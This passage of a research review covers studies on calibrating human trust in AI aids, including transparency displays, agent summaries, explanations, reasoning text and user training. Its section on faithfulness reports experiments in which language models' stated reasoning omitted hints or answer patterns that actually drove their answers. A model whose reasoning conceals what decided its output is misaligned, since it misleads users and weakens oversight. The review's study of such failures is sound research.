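They also write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency." If a display reveals that a drone often misjudges the wind, its operator should trust it less. They add an outcome that rates of over-reliance and under-reliance don't measure, in which the operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. A display that exposes a mistake is therefore useful only if the operator can correct it.

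Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), an early test of the model, asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. At every level, the agent was wrong on three of the eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

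With more transparency, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, and neither their workload nor their response times increased. The agent was right on five missions out of eight at every level, so the extra trust improved calibration only if participants had trusted it too little before, and a rise in trust ratings doesn't show whether they had. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two experiments based on the same model, in which trust rose as designers added levels but stopped rising when the display also showed uncertainty. That is closer to what Chen and colleagues intended, since uncertainty is the part of the display most likely to limit trust.

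### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment that measured separately how people handled right and wrong advice. In it, 131 students each chose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot the vehicle. A software recommender was right 75% of the time. Participants saw a basic display in half the missions, and in the other half they also saw bar graphs of how the recommender had scored each vehicle, with a symbol for every environmental factor it had included, such as rain.

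Users could catch the recommender's mistakes by comparing the graphs with the map. If the recommender had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. If it had miscalculated the effect of rain, the graph showed the wrong number.

With the graphs, participants accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster and reported less workload, but they did not reject more of the wrong ones. They also trusted the recommender more and became more inclined to agree with it in general.

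An invented example shows how this can count as an improvement. Suppose a user receives 75 right recommendations and 25 wrong ones. With the basic display, she accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones. With the graphs, she accepts 66 of the right ones and still rejects 15 of the wrong ones. Her under-reliance falls from 20% to 12%, while her over-reliance stays at 40%. She makes 81 correct decisions instead of 75 and is better overall at telling right advice from wrong. But if following a wrong recommendation does five times the harm of rejecting a right one, the total harm falls only from 65 units to 59, because the 10 wrong recommendations she follows account for 50 units with either display.

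This is probably because people do not examine the extra information closely when they expect the advice to be right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an earlier experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the aid was before each block of missions. Fuller displays helped people catch wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. Bhaskara and colleagues found that people with a fuller display rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong advice.

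People may also check less because the display seems to do the checking for them. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), more transparency led participants to verify the automation less often but did not make their decisions more accurate. The paper counts the reduced checking as a benefit, partly because participants no longer spent extra time on high-risk decisions. That is reasonable if the display contains everything the person would have checked, but riskier if the display and the advice depend on the same faulty sensor, because both will be wrong and the graphs will still look consistent.

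Telling people how well their trust matches the aid's reliability does not seem to solve this. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that such feedback neither helped people use the advice more accurately nor added to the benefits of transparency.

### What reviews of live displays found

The most detailed review is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022). They found 17 experiments in safety-critical fields that compared more and less transparent automation. Trust was not one of their outcomes, so the review can't show whether greater transparency helps users calibrate their trust. The closest measure is how well people accepted the automation's correct proposals and rejected its incorrect ones.

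The results depended on the operator's job. In six experiments, people responded to proposals from the automation. Three of these found that transparency improved both acceptance of correct proposals and rejection of incorrect ones, and none of the six found a change in workload. The results for rejection are better than in the 2024 experiment, which suggests that the task or the design of the display matters. People who supervised automation and could step in also tended to benefit. When people only watched, the evidence was unclear, partly because there was little performance to measure.

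Showing operators more information did not usually increase their workload. Only two of the experiments found an increase, and several found a decrease. An operator who can read the machine's plan on a screen doesn't have to reconstruct it from memory.

Where designers put information about what automation is doing seems to matter. In three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear plant. In the first two, the displays showed what the automatic equipment was doing, partly next to the components, and operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported less workload. In the third, a single agent automated the whole plant, and the agent's activities appeared on separate screens. Operators showed no overall benefit and detected fewer problems. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate screens drew attention away from the plant, though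 the change to a single agent could also have contributed.

These nuclear operators were unusual, since 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts. The number of participants ranged from 10 to 176, and the reviewers counted how many studies had results in each direction without estimating an average effect. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi estimated one in a meta-analysis of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This is not evidence that transparency has no effect. With so few studies, and results that differ as much as those from the nuclear plant, the average would be hard to estimate precisely and of little use to a designer.

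Van de Merwe's later dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, supports the more favourable reading in one setting, autonomous collision avoidance. It reports that showing people the system's reasoning affected their situation awareness and performance but not their workload.

### Summaries of how an agent behaves

A live display shows only the situations that arise while the user is watching. Someone deciding whether to ride in a self-driving car would want to know how it behaves when a child runs into the road, but she could watch it for weeks without seeing that happen.

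Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed an algorithm that picks out the important moments and shows them as short video clips. It works on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions lead to good results. Many of these agents learn an action value, an estimate of the total future reward from taking a particular action in a particular situation. The algorithm uses these values to measure how much a choice matters:

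> importance = value of the best action − value of the worst action

If a car's agent assigns a value of 10 to braking and −90 to continuing, the situation scores 100, the difference between the two. If it assigns 10 and 8 to two lanes of an empty road, the situation scores 2, because either lane would turn out about equally well.

To build a summary, the algorithm runs the agent in simulation and calculates the importance of each situation as it arises. In the experiments, it ran 50 simulations and kept five clips. Whenever a new situation was more important than the least important one in the summary, the algorithm replaced the old clip with the new one. Each clip lasted 40 steps, including ten after the important moment, so that viewers could see what the agent did and what followed. A minimum gap between clips prevented overlaps.

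This can produce five nearly identical clips if the most important situations resemble each other. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, so a near-repeat can't replace a clip of something different.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. They trained three agents for different lengths of time, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for choosing the better agent.

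The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, if people had chosen correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would have chosen correctly 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. Clips from the start of play were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Viewers often described the best agent as risky, perhaps because it took more chances early on.

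In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied summaries helped most in choosing between the two agents closest in skill. The odds of a correct choice there were about four times as high as with the basic summaries. Viewers often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. Their confidence didn't reliably reflect their accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate than random clips did but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who watch a short summary can't know what it leaves out.

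The summaries therefore helped people rank agents, but ranking agents is not the same as calibrating trust in them, an objection Wischnewski and colleagues made to similar studies. Viewers did not have to predict where their chosen agent would fail.

### Situations that the agent misjudges

The way HIGHLIGHTS selects clips makes such failures hard to find. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), clips with the largest differences in value tend to represent an agent's best performance. This follows from the formula, because a large difference means that the agent's own estimates separate good actions from bad ones, so the agent will usually take the good action.

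An agent may make its worst mistakes where its value estimates barely distinguish good actions from bad ones. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road away from a crossing, and the car's agent values braking at 10 and continuing at 9. The situation's importance score is the difference, 1, so it never appears in the summary, even though a passenger would consider it one of the most important. Amir and Amir acknowledge that importance depends on the agent's own values and that poor agents may overlook situations people care about. They suggest, among other things, combining the values of several agents.

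Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, show users an agent's critical states, which are the situations where its values imply that the choice of action matters greatly. Users can also learn from which situations are missing. If a self-driving car's critical states include pedestrians on crossings but not pedestrians elsewhere, the passenger should be ready to take over when someone crosses in the middle of the road.

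They also measure importance differently, by subtracting the average value of all the actions from the best:

> criticality = value of the best action − average value of all actions

The table compares the two measures for an agent with four possible actions.

| Situation | Action values | Best − worst | Best − average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one action is safe | 10, −90, −90, −90 | 100 | 75 |
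| Only one action is dangerous | 10, 10, 10, −90 | 100 | 25 |
| Little is at stake | 10, 9, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 |

HIGHLIGHTS gives the first two situations the same score, although an agent acting at random would fail in three cases out of four in the first and only one in four in the second. Measuring from the average picks out situations in which the agent needs skill to avoid failure. It also makes the score less sensitive to a single absurd action that no agent would take. Amir and Amir acknowledge that HIGHLIGHTS, their own measure, has this weakness.

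Like HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the method avoids near-duplicates. In the driving study, Huang and colleagues took the most critical 10% of 10,000 moments, sorted them into ten groups of similar situations, and showed the most critical one from each group.

In a first study of how people respond to flaws in a set of critical states, 72 people learned about an agent that controlled one paddle in the table-tennis video game Pong. Some saw a correct set of critical states, others saw a set with one flaw, and a comparison group read only that the agent won 95% of its games. Participants then said in which situations they would take control.

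When the set showed the agent making a wrong move, people trusted it much less than when the set was correct. When an important situation was missing from the set, their trust ratings did not fall, and there was only weak evidence that they took control more often. People had much more trouble noticing a missing situation than a visible mistake, even in a game as simple as Pong, and a passenger would have to notice what was missing from a set about city traffic. Almost half of the people who had seen the agent act correctly in both critical situations still chose to take over in such a situation.

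In the main study, 60 people judged two agents that steered a car along a simulated highway. The first crashed about once every 700 time steps and the second about once every 640, but the second also failed in a few simple situations that the first handled. Each participant saw either critical states, randomly chosen states or a minute of ordinary driving from both agents.

People who saw the critical states tended to give the better agent higher trust ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were, however, significantly more inclined to take control from the worse agent than from the better one, which was not true of either comparison group.

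This is evidence that critical states improve resolution between agents, but weaker evidence that people learned when to step in. The researchers plotted the answers for each situation, but their statistical test combined all seven critical ones, so it can't show whether participants took over mainly in the situations the worse agent failed. People who saw critical states were also less inclined to take over from either agent than people in the other groups. Huang and colleagues treat this as a gain in trust, but both cars were prone to crashing, so the method needs a test of whether that trust is deserved.

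Later researchers have extended or replaced the clips. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes summaries that mark the part of the image that led to each action, and a method called CoViz that compares the outcome of the agent's action with the likely outcome of another. It also describes a way to search for an agent's weaknesses by generating situations that meet a user's goal, so the search need not depend on the agent's own estimate of what matters. *From Actions to Words* (2025) replaces clips with written summaries and compares them with HIGHLIGHTS in a user study.

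All the methods based on action values are hard to apply to agents built on language models. These agents usually have no table of values for a fixed list of actions, so their developers would need another way to decide which moments to show.

### Highlights and simple models

A user judging a single output may want a reason for that output. If an AI labels a hotel review as fake, for example, an explanation might highlight the words that counted most towards that label. A developer can also replace a complex model with one simple enough for users to follow, such as one that estimates a house's price by adding a set amount for each fact about the house.

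People find it easier to understand what a model will do when it is simple, but that understanding doesn't necessarily improve how they rely on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. The models gave essentially the same predictions but differed in whether they used two facts about an apartment or eight, and in whether participants could see how the model combined them.

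People who could see inside the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers attribute this to information overload, because participants who were busy with the numbers may have overlooked that the apartment was unusual.

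Explanations can also make people more willing to agree with an AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI about as accurate as they were, so that each could in principle correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the AI than alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

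The user in the harbour table who defers at random shows the same pattern. So did people who saw similar examples in the study of explanation styles described earlier.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues replied in 2023 that explanations had failed because most of them didn't make it easier to check the advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. A simplified version of the argument is:

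> check if: chance that the advice is wrong × gain from catching the mistake > effort of checking

Suppose the harbour user gains 10 cents by catching a wrong label, and would need to gain at least 5 cents to make studying a picture worth the effort. The aid is wrong in 40% of foggy pictures, so checking one gains her 4 cents on average, and she accepts the label without checking. Now suppose the aid outlines what it has taken for the ship's funnel, which makes checking easier, so that a gain of 2 cents is enough. Checking is now worthwhile in fog. In clear pictures, only 10% of labels are wrong, so checking one would gain her just 1 cent on average, and she sensibly goes on accepting those labels.

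An explanation can also change how much checking seems to be worth. If a fluent paragraph about hull shapes convinces her that the foggy label has only a 10% chance of being wrong, checking seems to be worth 1 cent, so she stops checking even if the effort is still only 2 cents. Explanations can therefore reduce over-reliance by making mistakes easy to see or increase it by making them seem unlikely.

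Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies, in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. A maze suits this test because a person can see at once whether a highlighted path runs through a wall, while solving a large maze takes effort. Over-reliance varied with how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. The results show that over-reliance isn't simply a fixed human bias, and that explanations can reduce it.

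Few real tasks are like a maze, where an explanation can make the answer easy to check. Highlighted words in a hotel review show what counted towards the AI's answer, but the user still has to decide whether those words are signs of a fake. To apply the argument, designers need to ask whether users can verify the explanation more easily than the answer. For medical images or legal advice, they may often be unable to.

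*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a detectable difference. This is consistent with Vasconcelos's argument, since averaging across all explanations could hide gains from those that are easy to check. But it is evidence against the idea that any explanation will help. The meta-analysis measured the quality of final decisions, so it can't show how well participants' trust was calibrated.

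### Visible reasoning text

A language model can generate a paragraph of reasons for any answer, and many newer models generate a long chain of reasoning before the answer, which users can sometimes read. This text is easier to follow than a table of feature weights, and it can include details that a reader can check, such as a sum or a date.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how features of a model's responses affect how much people rely on them. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual questions, to learn which features mattered, and then varied those features in a controlled experiment. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

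Sources reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance, as a designer would want. This fits the argument about easy checking. A source gives the reader something outside the model to compare with the answer, whereas an explanation comes from the same model and may repeat its mistake in greater detail. Steyvers and colleagues had similarly found that longer explanations raised trust without making people better at spotting errors.

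*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, distinguishes helping users understand the AI and its reliability from encouraging them to consider the evidence for themselves. Explanations and confidence scores serve the first purpose, while the second is served by sources and by designs that make users think before they accept an answer.

The second approach also did better in *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several kinds of support for high-stakes decisions. When the AI asked users reflective questions, they became more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its incorrect ones. Users found detailed reasoning helpful, but it did not immediately change how much they relied on the AI. They also appreciated information that compared options, but it did not necessarily improve their reliance. Users' opinions about what helps them are therefore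 a poor basis for choosing between designs.

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) points out that many everyday decisions have no clear-cut answer and depend on the person's circumstances. It presents an interface that lets users view and control a model's chain of reasoning. For someone deciding whether to move to another city, the most useful part of the reasoning may be an assumption she can correct, such as how much she minds a long commute. Over-reliance rates can't measure that benefit, for the reason Benk and Sokol gave.

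### Does the reasoning match the computation?

A model's reasoning text may not be an accurate record of how it reached its answer, though readers may take it as one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* notes that a model's explanation describes why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model produced it. Text that comes before the answer is more likely to be an accurate record, because the model can use it in computing the answer, but the answer may still depend on something the text leaves out.

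Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it matches what led to the output, but they test for this in different ways. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a test that measures how strongly a model's explanation supports or contradicts its answer, and reports that many explanations fail to match the model's own output. This test detects open contradictions but not explanations that fit the answer yet had nothing to do with producing it.

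A model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer. To detect this, researchers change something in the question and see whether the answer changes. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern.

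*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes a similar test of models that reason at length before answering. Researchers added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In most cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates don't describe current systems, but the results show that long, detailed reasoning can omit a decisive influence.

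An aid's stated reasoning can help a user check an answer even if it doesn't reflect how the aid reached that answer. If the reasoning includes a sum, for example, she can redo it. But she can't safely use unfaithful reasoning to predict when the aid will fail. If the harbour aid gives careful arguments about hull shapes, she will expect it to cope with an unfamiliar port. If its labels actually depend on which quay the ship is at, she will be wrong about every port where ferries and freighters share a quay.

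## Teaching users how the aid works and where it fails

Suppose the harbour aid's labels depend on which quay a ship is at. Its written arguments about hull shapes would then mislead the user, but an instructor could correct her before her first shift.

An instructor could explain to a user that developers trained the aid on ports where ferries and freighters used separate quays, so it learned to recognise the quay as well as the ship. He could instead tell her only that the aid is unreliable wherever both kinds of ship share a quay. Or he could show her twenty pictures from such a port, ask her each time whether she would follow the aid, and then give her the right answer.

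A user who learns only the mechanism has to work out the consequences herself, though she may also foresee a problem that nobody listed, such as a ferry moored at the freight quay for repairs. A stated limit is easier to apply but covers only failures the developers know about. Examples show her what difficult cases look like and let her practise deciding, but she may draw the wrong conclusion about what the cases have in common.

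### Explaining the mechanism

Oduor (2006), in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, asked people to run a simulated city and keep its population healthy by adding hospitals, housing and businesses. An aid suggested what to build, and it was highly reliable for some participants and less reliable for others. Some participants saw the step-by-step procedure behind the suggestions as text, some saw it as a diagram, and some didn't see it at all.

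Showing people the procedure affected how much they trusted the aid, whatever the format, and also how well they ran the city. An overall effect on trust doesn't show whether calibration improved. Testing that would require comparing trust with reliability separately for the more and less reliable versions of the aid.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues found in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003) that an accurate explanation can raise trust too far. Students used an automated detector to help them decide whether photographs of terrain at a US army base contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they assumed the detector was trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

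The researchers told some students why the detector might err. It looked for human shapes, and other things, such as the shading from a tree, sometimes look similar. Students who knew this trusted and relied on the detector more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

The explanation left out how often shadows caused the detector to make mistakes. Shadows might cause errors in 5% of photographs with one detector and 40% with another, and the same explanation would be true of both. Without error rates, the explanation mostly gives users a reason to excuse each new mistake. To judge how far to trust the detector, they also need its error rate, ideally with and without heavy shadow, as in a reliability table.

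### Matching trust to the situation

*Trust in Decision Aids: A Model and a Training Strategy* (Cohen, Parasuraman and colleagues, 1997) proposes a way to teach users an aid's limits. In its situation-specific trust model, trust is the user's prediction of how well the aid will perform in the current circumstances, and she revises it as she learns more about the case. Lee and See took their idea of resolution from this line of work.

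The harbour aid's test results illustrate the model. Before a picture arrives, the user expects the aid to be right 80% of the time. When she sees fog, she should lower that to 60%. If ferries and freighters are equally common, a "ferry" label then raises the figure to 70%, and a "freighter" label lowers it to 57%.

The training strategy also covers how she decides whether to accept the label, overrule it or check further. If the ship is still half an hour away, she can radio it and ask. If it is about to enter the channel, she has no time to ask and should go with her own judgement, because she gets 75% of foggy pictures right on her own. She has to learn in training which cues matter, what each one implies about the aid, and when checking is worth the time.

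Masalonis (2000) applied situation-specific trust to air traffic control in a doctoral dissertation. Lee and See cite it in support of training people on how context changes an aid's performance. The approach suits this job because controllers can see many of the relevant cues on their screens. For instance, a tool that predicts conflicts by projecting each aircraft's present course will do worse when an aircraft is about to turn, and the controller often knows about the turn in advance.

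### What drivers remember from the manual

Teaching users an aid's limits works only if they remember them. In *The Evolution of Mental Model, Trust and Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control in Relation to Initial Information*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) followed 51 drivers for six weeks. Each drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times with the same adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to hold a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. One group had read a correct description of the system, a second had read a flattering one that left out its problems, and a third had read about problems that never occurred.

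With use, all three groups' mental models moved towards the correct description. Trust grew steadily among drivers who had read that description. It also grew among those who had read the false warnings, though from a lower starting point. Trust kept falling among drivers who had not heard about the real problems. Beggiato and Krems concluded that failures don't damage trust when people know about them in advance.

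The drivers' beliefs about the system are better evidence of calibration than their trust ratings, because researchers could compare those beliefs with what the system did. The beliefs became more accurate as the drivers used the system.

But problems that drivers had read about and never met tended to drop out of their mental models. This helped the group with the false warnings, but it would harm a driver who had read about a real fault that occurs once a year, because she would probably have stopped expecting it by the time it happened. Teaching limits once, before first use, is therefore weakest for rare failures, which people also can't learn about from ordinary use. Repeating the warning, or showing it when the conditions for the failure arise, might help.

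In *The More You Know*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) measured trust repeatedly during simulated drives in a highly automated car. A malfunction lowered trust temporarily, and trust recovered as the car went on driving without errors. In the second of their two experiments, participants who had received fuller information about the system before the drive did not show this drop.

Steady trust after a malfunction is appropriate if the driver expected malfunctions of that kind about that often. If she has read that the car loses track of lane markings in heavy rain, she learns little when it does. If it loses them on a dry road, she should trust it less, and information that kept her trust steady there too would have made her calibration worse. An experiment could distinguish appropriate trust from misplaced trust by including one malfunction that the advance information covers and one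 that it doesn't.

### Choosing examples that correct the user

Most instructors choose examples by intuition. Hussein Mozannar and his co-authors developed software that chooses examples intended to correct users' mistaken beliefs about when to rely on the aid.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) describe the first version of their teaching method in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. They assume that a user starts with her own rule for when to follow the aid, and that each example she learns from replaces that rule for similar cases. The software looks for the example that would prevent the most bad decisions under this assumption, then looks for the next one as if she had learned the first.

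*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extends the method by also giving users a written rule for each group of cases. An invented example from the harbour shows the steps.

First, the developers collect pictures for which they know the right answer, the aid's label and the answers people give without the aid. They also need to know, or assume, when the user currently follows the aid. Our user follows it in clear weather and ignores it in fog.

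Next, the software looks for groups of similar pictures in which this rule goes wrong. It represents each picture as a list of numbers, so that similar pictures lie close together, and searches for neighbourhoods where the other choice would do better. Suppose it finds one among 100 foggy pictures:

| Foggy pictures | Number | Aid right | User right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's lights visible | 25 | 22 (88%) | 15 (60%) |
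| Ship's lights not visible | 75 | 38 (51%) | 60 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 60 (60%) | 75 (75%) |

Ignoring the aid in fog is right on average but wrong for this quarter of the pictures. Perhaps the aid has learned the pattern of lights on a ferry, which the user can't make out. The value of teaching her about the group is:

> gain = pictures the aid gets right − pictures the user gets right = 22 − 15 = 7

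If she follows the aid whenever she can see the ship's lights, and uses her own judgment on the other foggy pictures, she will be right on 82 of the 100 pictures instead of 75.

A language model then drafts a description of the group from what the pictures contain, such as "foggy pictures with bright lights". The software checks this against pictures outside the group and finds some that also fit, in which the lights belong to buildings on the quay. The language model uses these counterexamples to write a narrower description, "foggy pictures in which the ship's own lights are visible". Without this step, a user would learn the first description and follow the aid in cases where it does badly.

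Finally, the user practises. She sees a foggy picture with a row of lights along a deck, calls the ship a freighter, and sees that the aid has correctly labelled it a ferry. The lesson then gives her the rule and the success rates, 88% for the aid and 60% for people like her. She goes through examples from other groups in the same way.

Unlike a basic reliability breakdown, this method accounts for the person's own accuracy in each group and skips groups where she already makes the right choice.

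In the 2022 experiment, online workers answered questions that required them to combine several facts, with help from an AI. Their performance improved when they drew the right lessons from the examples, so good examples alone were not enough. This may be why the later version gives users the rule in words. User studies of that version found that onboarding could make people more accurate with an AI. The improvement was clearer when they had to spot traffic lights in street photographs than when they answered multiple-choice questions.

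Measuring accuracy is reasonable for a method that aims to improve decisions, but it doesn't show what participants believed about the AI. The method also needs many unaided human answers, and a new version of the aid could make the rules obsolete. Any search for weak conditions can turn up differences that are partly luck, possibly including the one in the table, so developers should confirm each group on new pictures before teaching it.

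Another kind of lesson teaches people the patterns a model has found in its data, to improve their own performance at the task. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested such tutorials with people trying to spot fake hotel reviews. Some tutorials gave guidelines, and others gave examples that software had selected and explained. The tutorials improved people's performance both with and without the model's help. In the second experiment, neither the guidelines nor a statement of the model's accuracy significantly changed trust in its predictions. Participants found the training useful but often couldn't see why a word such as "Chicago" should suggest a fake review, so they could memorise the pattern but had no way to work out when it would fail.

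### Five ways to introduce a skin-cancer aid

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared several introductions to the same aid in a preregistered experiment. The 418 participants came from a UK sample matched to the population by age, sex and region. Each person judged 15 predictions about whether a mole was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

For each case, participants saw a photograph of the mole and two scores from 0 to 100, one for melanoma and one for how closely the case resembled those the model had learned from. A heat map marked the areas that had most influenced the prediction, next to an expert's outline of the mole. Participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. The 10% of participants with the best accuracy estimates earned a £1.50 bonus, so nobody gained by simply reporting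 high or low trust.

Before this, everyone had learned about the aid and the usual signs of melanoma. One group saw no example predictions. A second saw two in which the model was confident, a third saw two in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the mole was the same. Afterwards, the fifth group reported learning more about the aid's limits than the other groups did.

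The table gives the average ratings that the researchers' model estimates for each group, before adjustment for differences between participants. The first column combines the two trust ratings, which were almost identical.

| Introduction | Trust (out of 100) | Estimated accuracy (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67 | 69 |
| Two confident examples | 70 | 70 |
| Two unconfident examples | 71 | 73 |
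| One of each | 71 | 72 |
| One of each, plus the effect of distortions | 73 | 75 |

Showing examples where the model was most confident rather than least confident made no detectable difference. Surprisingly, people who had learned that a small blur could change the prediction trusted the aid more than people who had seen no examples, and this was the only fairly consistent difference between the groups.

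Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the aid's actual performance, using six performance figures. The first and last groups differed significantly on three of these figures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. The groups did not differ on a final questionnaire about general trust once the analysis accounted for how much participants had trusted AI beforehand. In their discussion, Ventura and colleagues call the differences inconsistent, which fits the results better than their claim in the abstract that disclosing limits had a reliable effect on case-by-case ratings.

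Even the consistent part can't be attributed to the limits alone, because the last group had also seen two examples. The fair comparison is with the fourth group, which saw the same kinds of example without the distortions. Trust differed between these two groups by about 2 points, which was not significant. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that disclosing this limit changed people's judgement in either direction.

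Calibration did not improve with experience either. Trust fell slightly over the 15 cases, but the trend was no longer significant once the analysis included the different introductions, and the researchers could not fit a reliable model of how calibration changed. Participants had little chance to learn because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses.

The researchers had divided the cases into five sets, and the model did better on some sets than on others. The set a participant received explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, while the introduction added only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good the predictions were, and that the cases people encounter matter more than what they learn beforehand.

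That inference is too strong, because the measure produces much of this pattern by itself. Suppose every participant gives a rating of 70 whatever they see. Those whose set contains 70% correct predictions will look perfectly calibrated, and those whose set contains 50% will be off by 20 points. The set will then explain all the variation in calibration, even though no participant has noticed how accurate the aid is. Scores on the general questionnaire show that something like this happened. The sets explained only 0.2% of the variation in those scores, but an average of 12% of the variation in how far the scores lay from the aid's performance.

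The unadjusted ratings are a better guide to what people noticed. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in case-by-case trust and the introduction added about 5%, so people reacted modestly, and about equally, to both. The researchers averaged each person's ratings over the 15 cases for these analyses, so the results don't show whether anyone trusted the wrong predictions less than the right ones.

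### Does general AI literacy protect users?

People give language models thousands of different tasks, too many to write a separate course for each. An attractive alternative is to teach general AI literacy, so that people learn how such systems work, how they tend to go wrong and how to question them, and can apply this to any task. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues for this approach. It recommends correcting common misconceptions, such as the belief that a model's explanations are always consistent, and replacing benchmark scores that mean little to the public with plain summaries of what to expect.

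*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites two early experiments in which a short text reduced over-reliance. In the 2021 experiment, the text warned people that an AI does worse on unfamiliar data. The five-minute text tested in 2023 also reduced under-reliance.

They also cite a finding that clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely than those extremely familiar with it to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation. This finding is harder to interpret. Familiar clinicians may have been better at spotting bad recommendations, or they may have been more sceptical of all of them. They may also have differed in other ways, since nobody had assigned them to learn about machine learning.

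Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, randomly assigned people to different tutorials or to none. With a tutorial, people who were good at the task themselves could learn to rely less on the model where it did badly, while people who were poor at the task did not change how much they relied on it. This makes sense if machine learning literacy mainly helps people see when to doubt an answer. Someone who has no better answer may reasonably keep the doubtful one, as participants did in several experiments with confidence scores.

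Puppart and Aru tested a short text about ChatGPT on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen read about how the model works, its limits and how to use it wisely, which took them about four minutes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then saw eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong, and chose whether to use each solution.

| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
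|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted (over-reliance) | 49% | 56% |
| Right solutions rejected (under-reliance) | 37% | 19% |
| Appropriate decisions | 57% | 63% |

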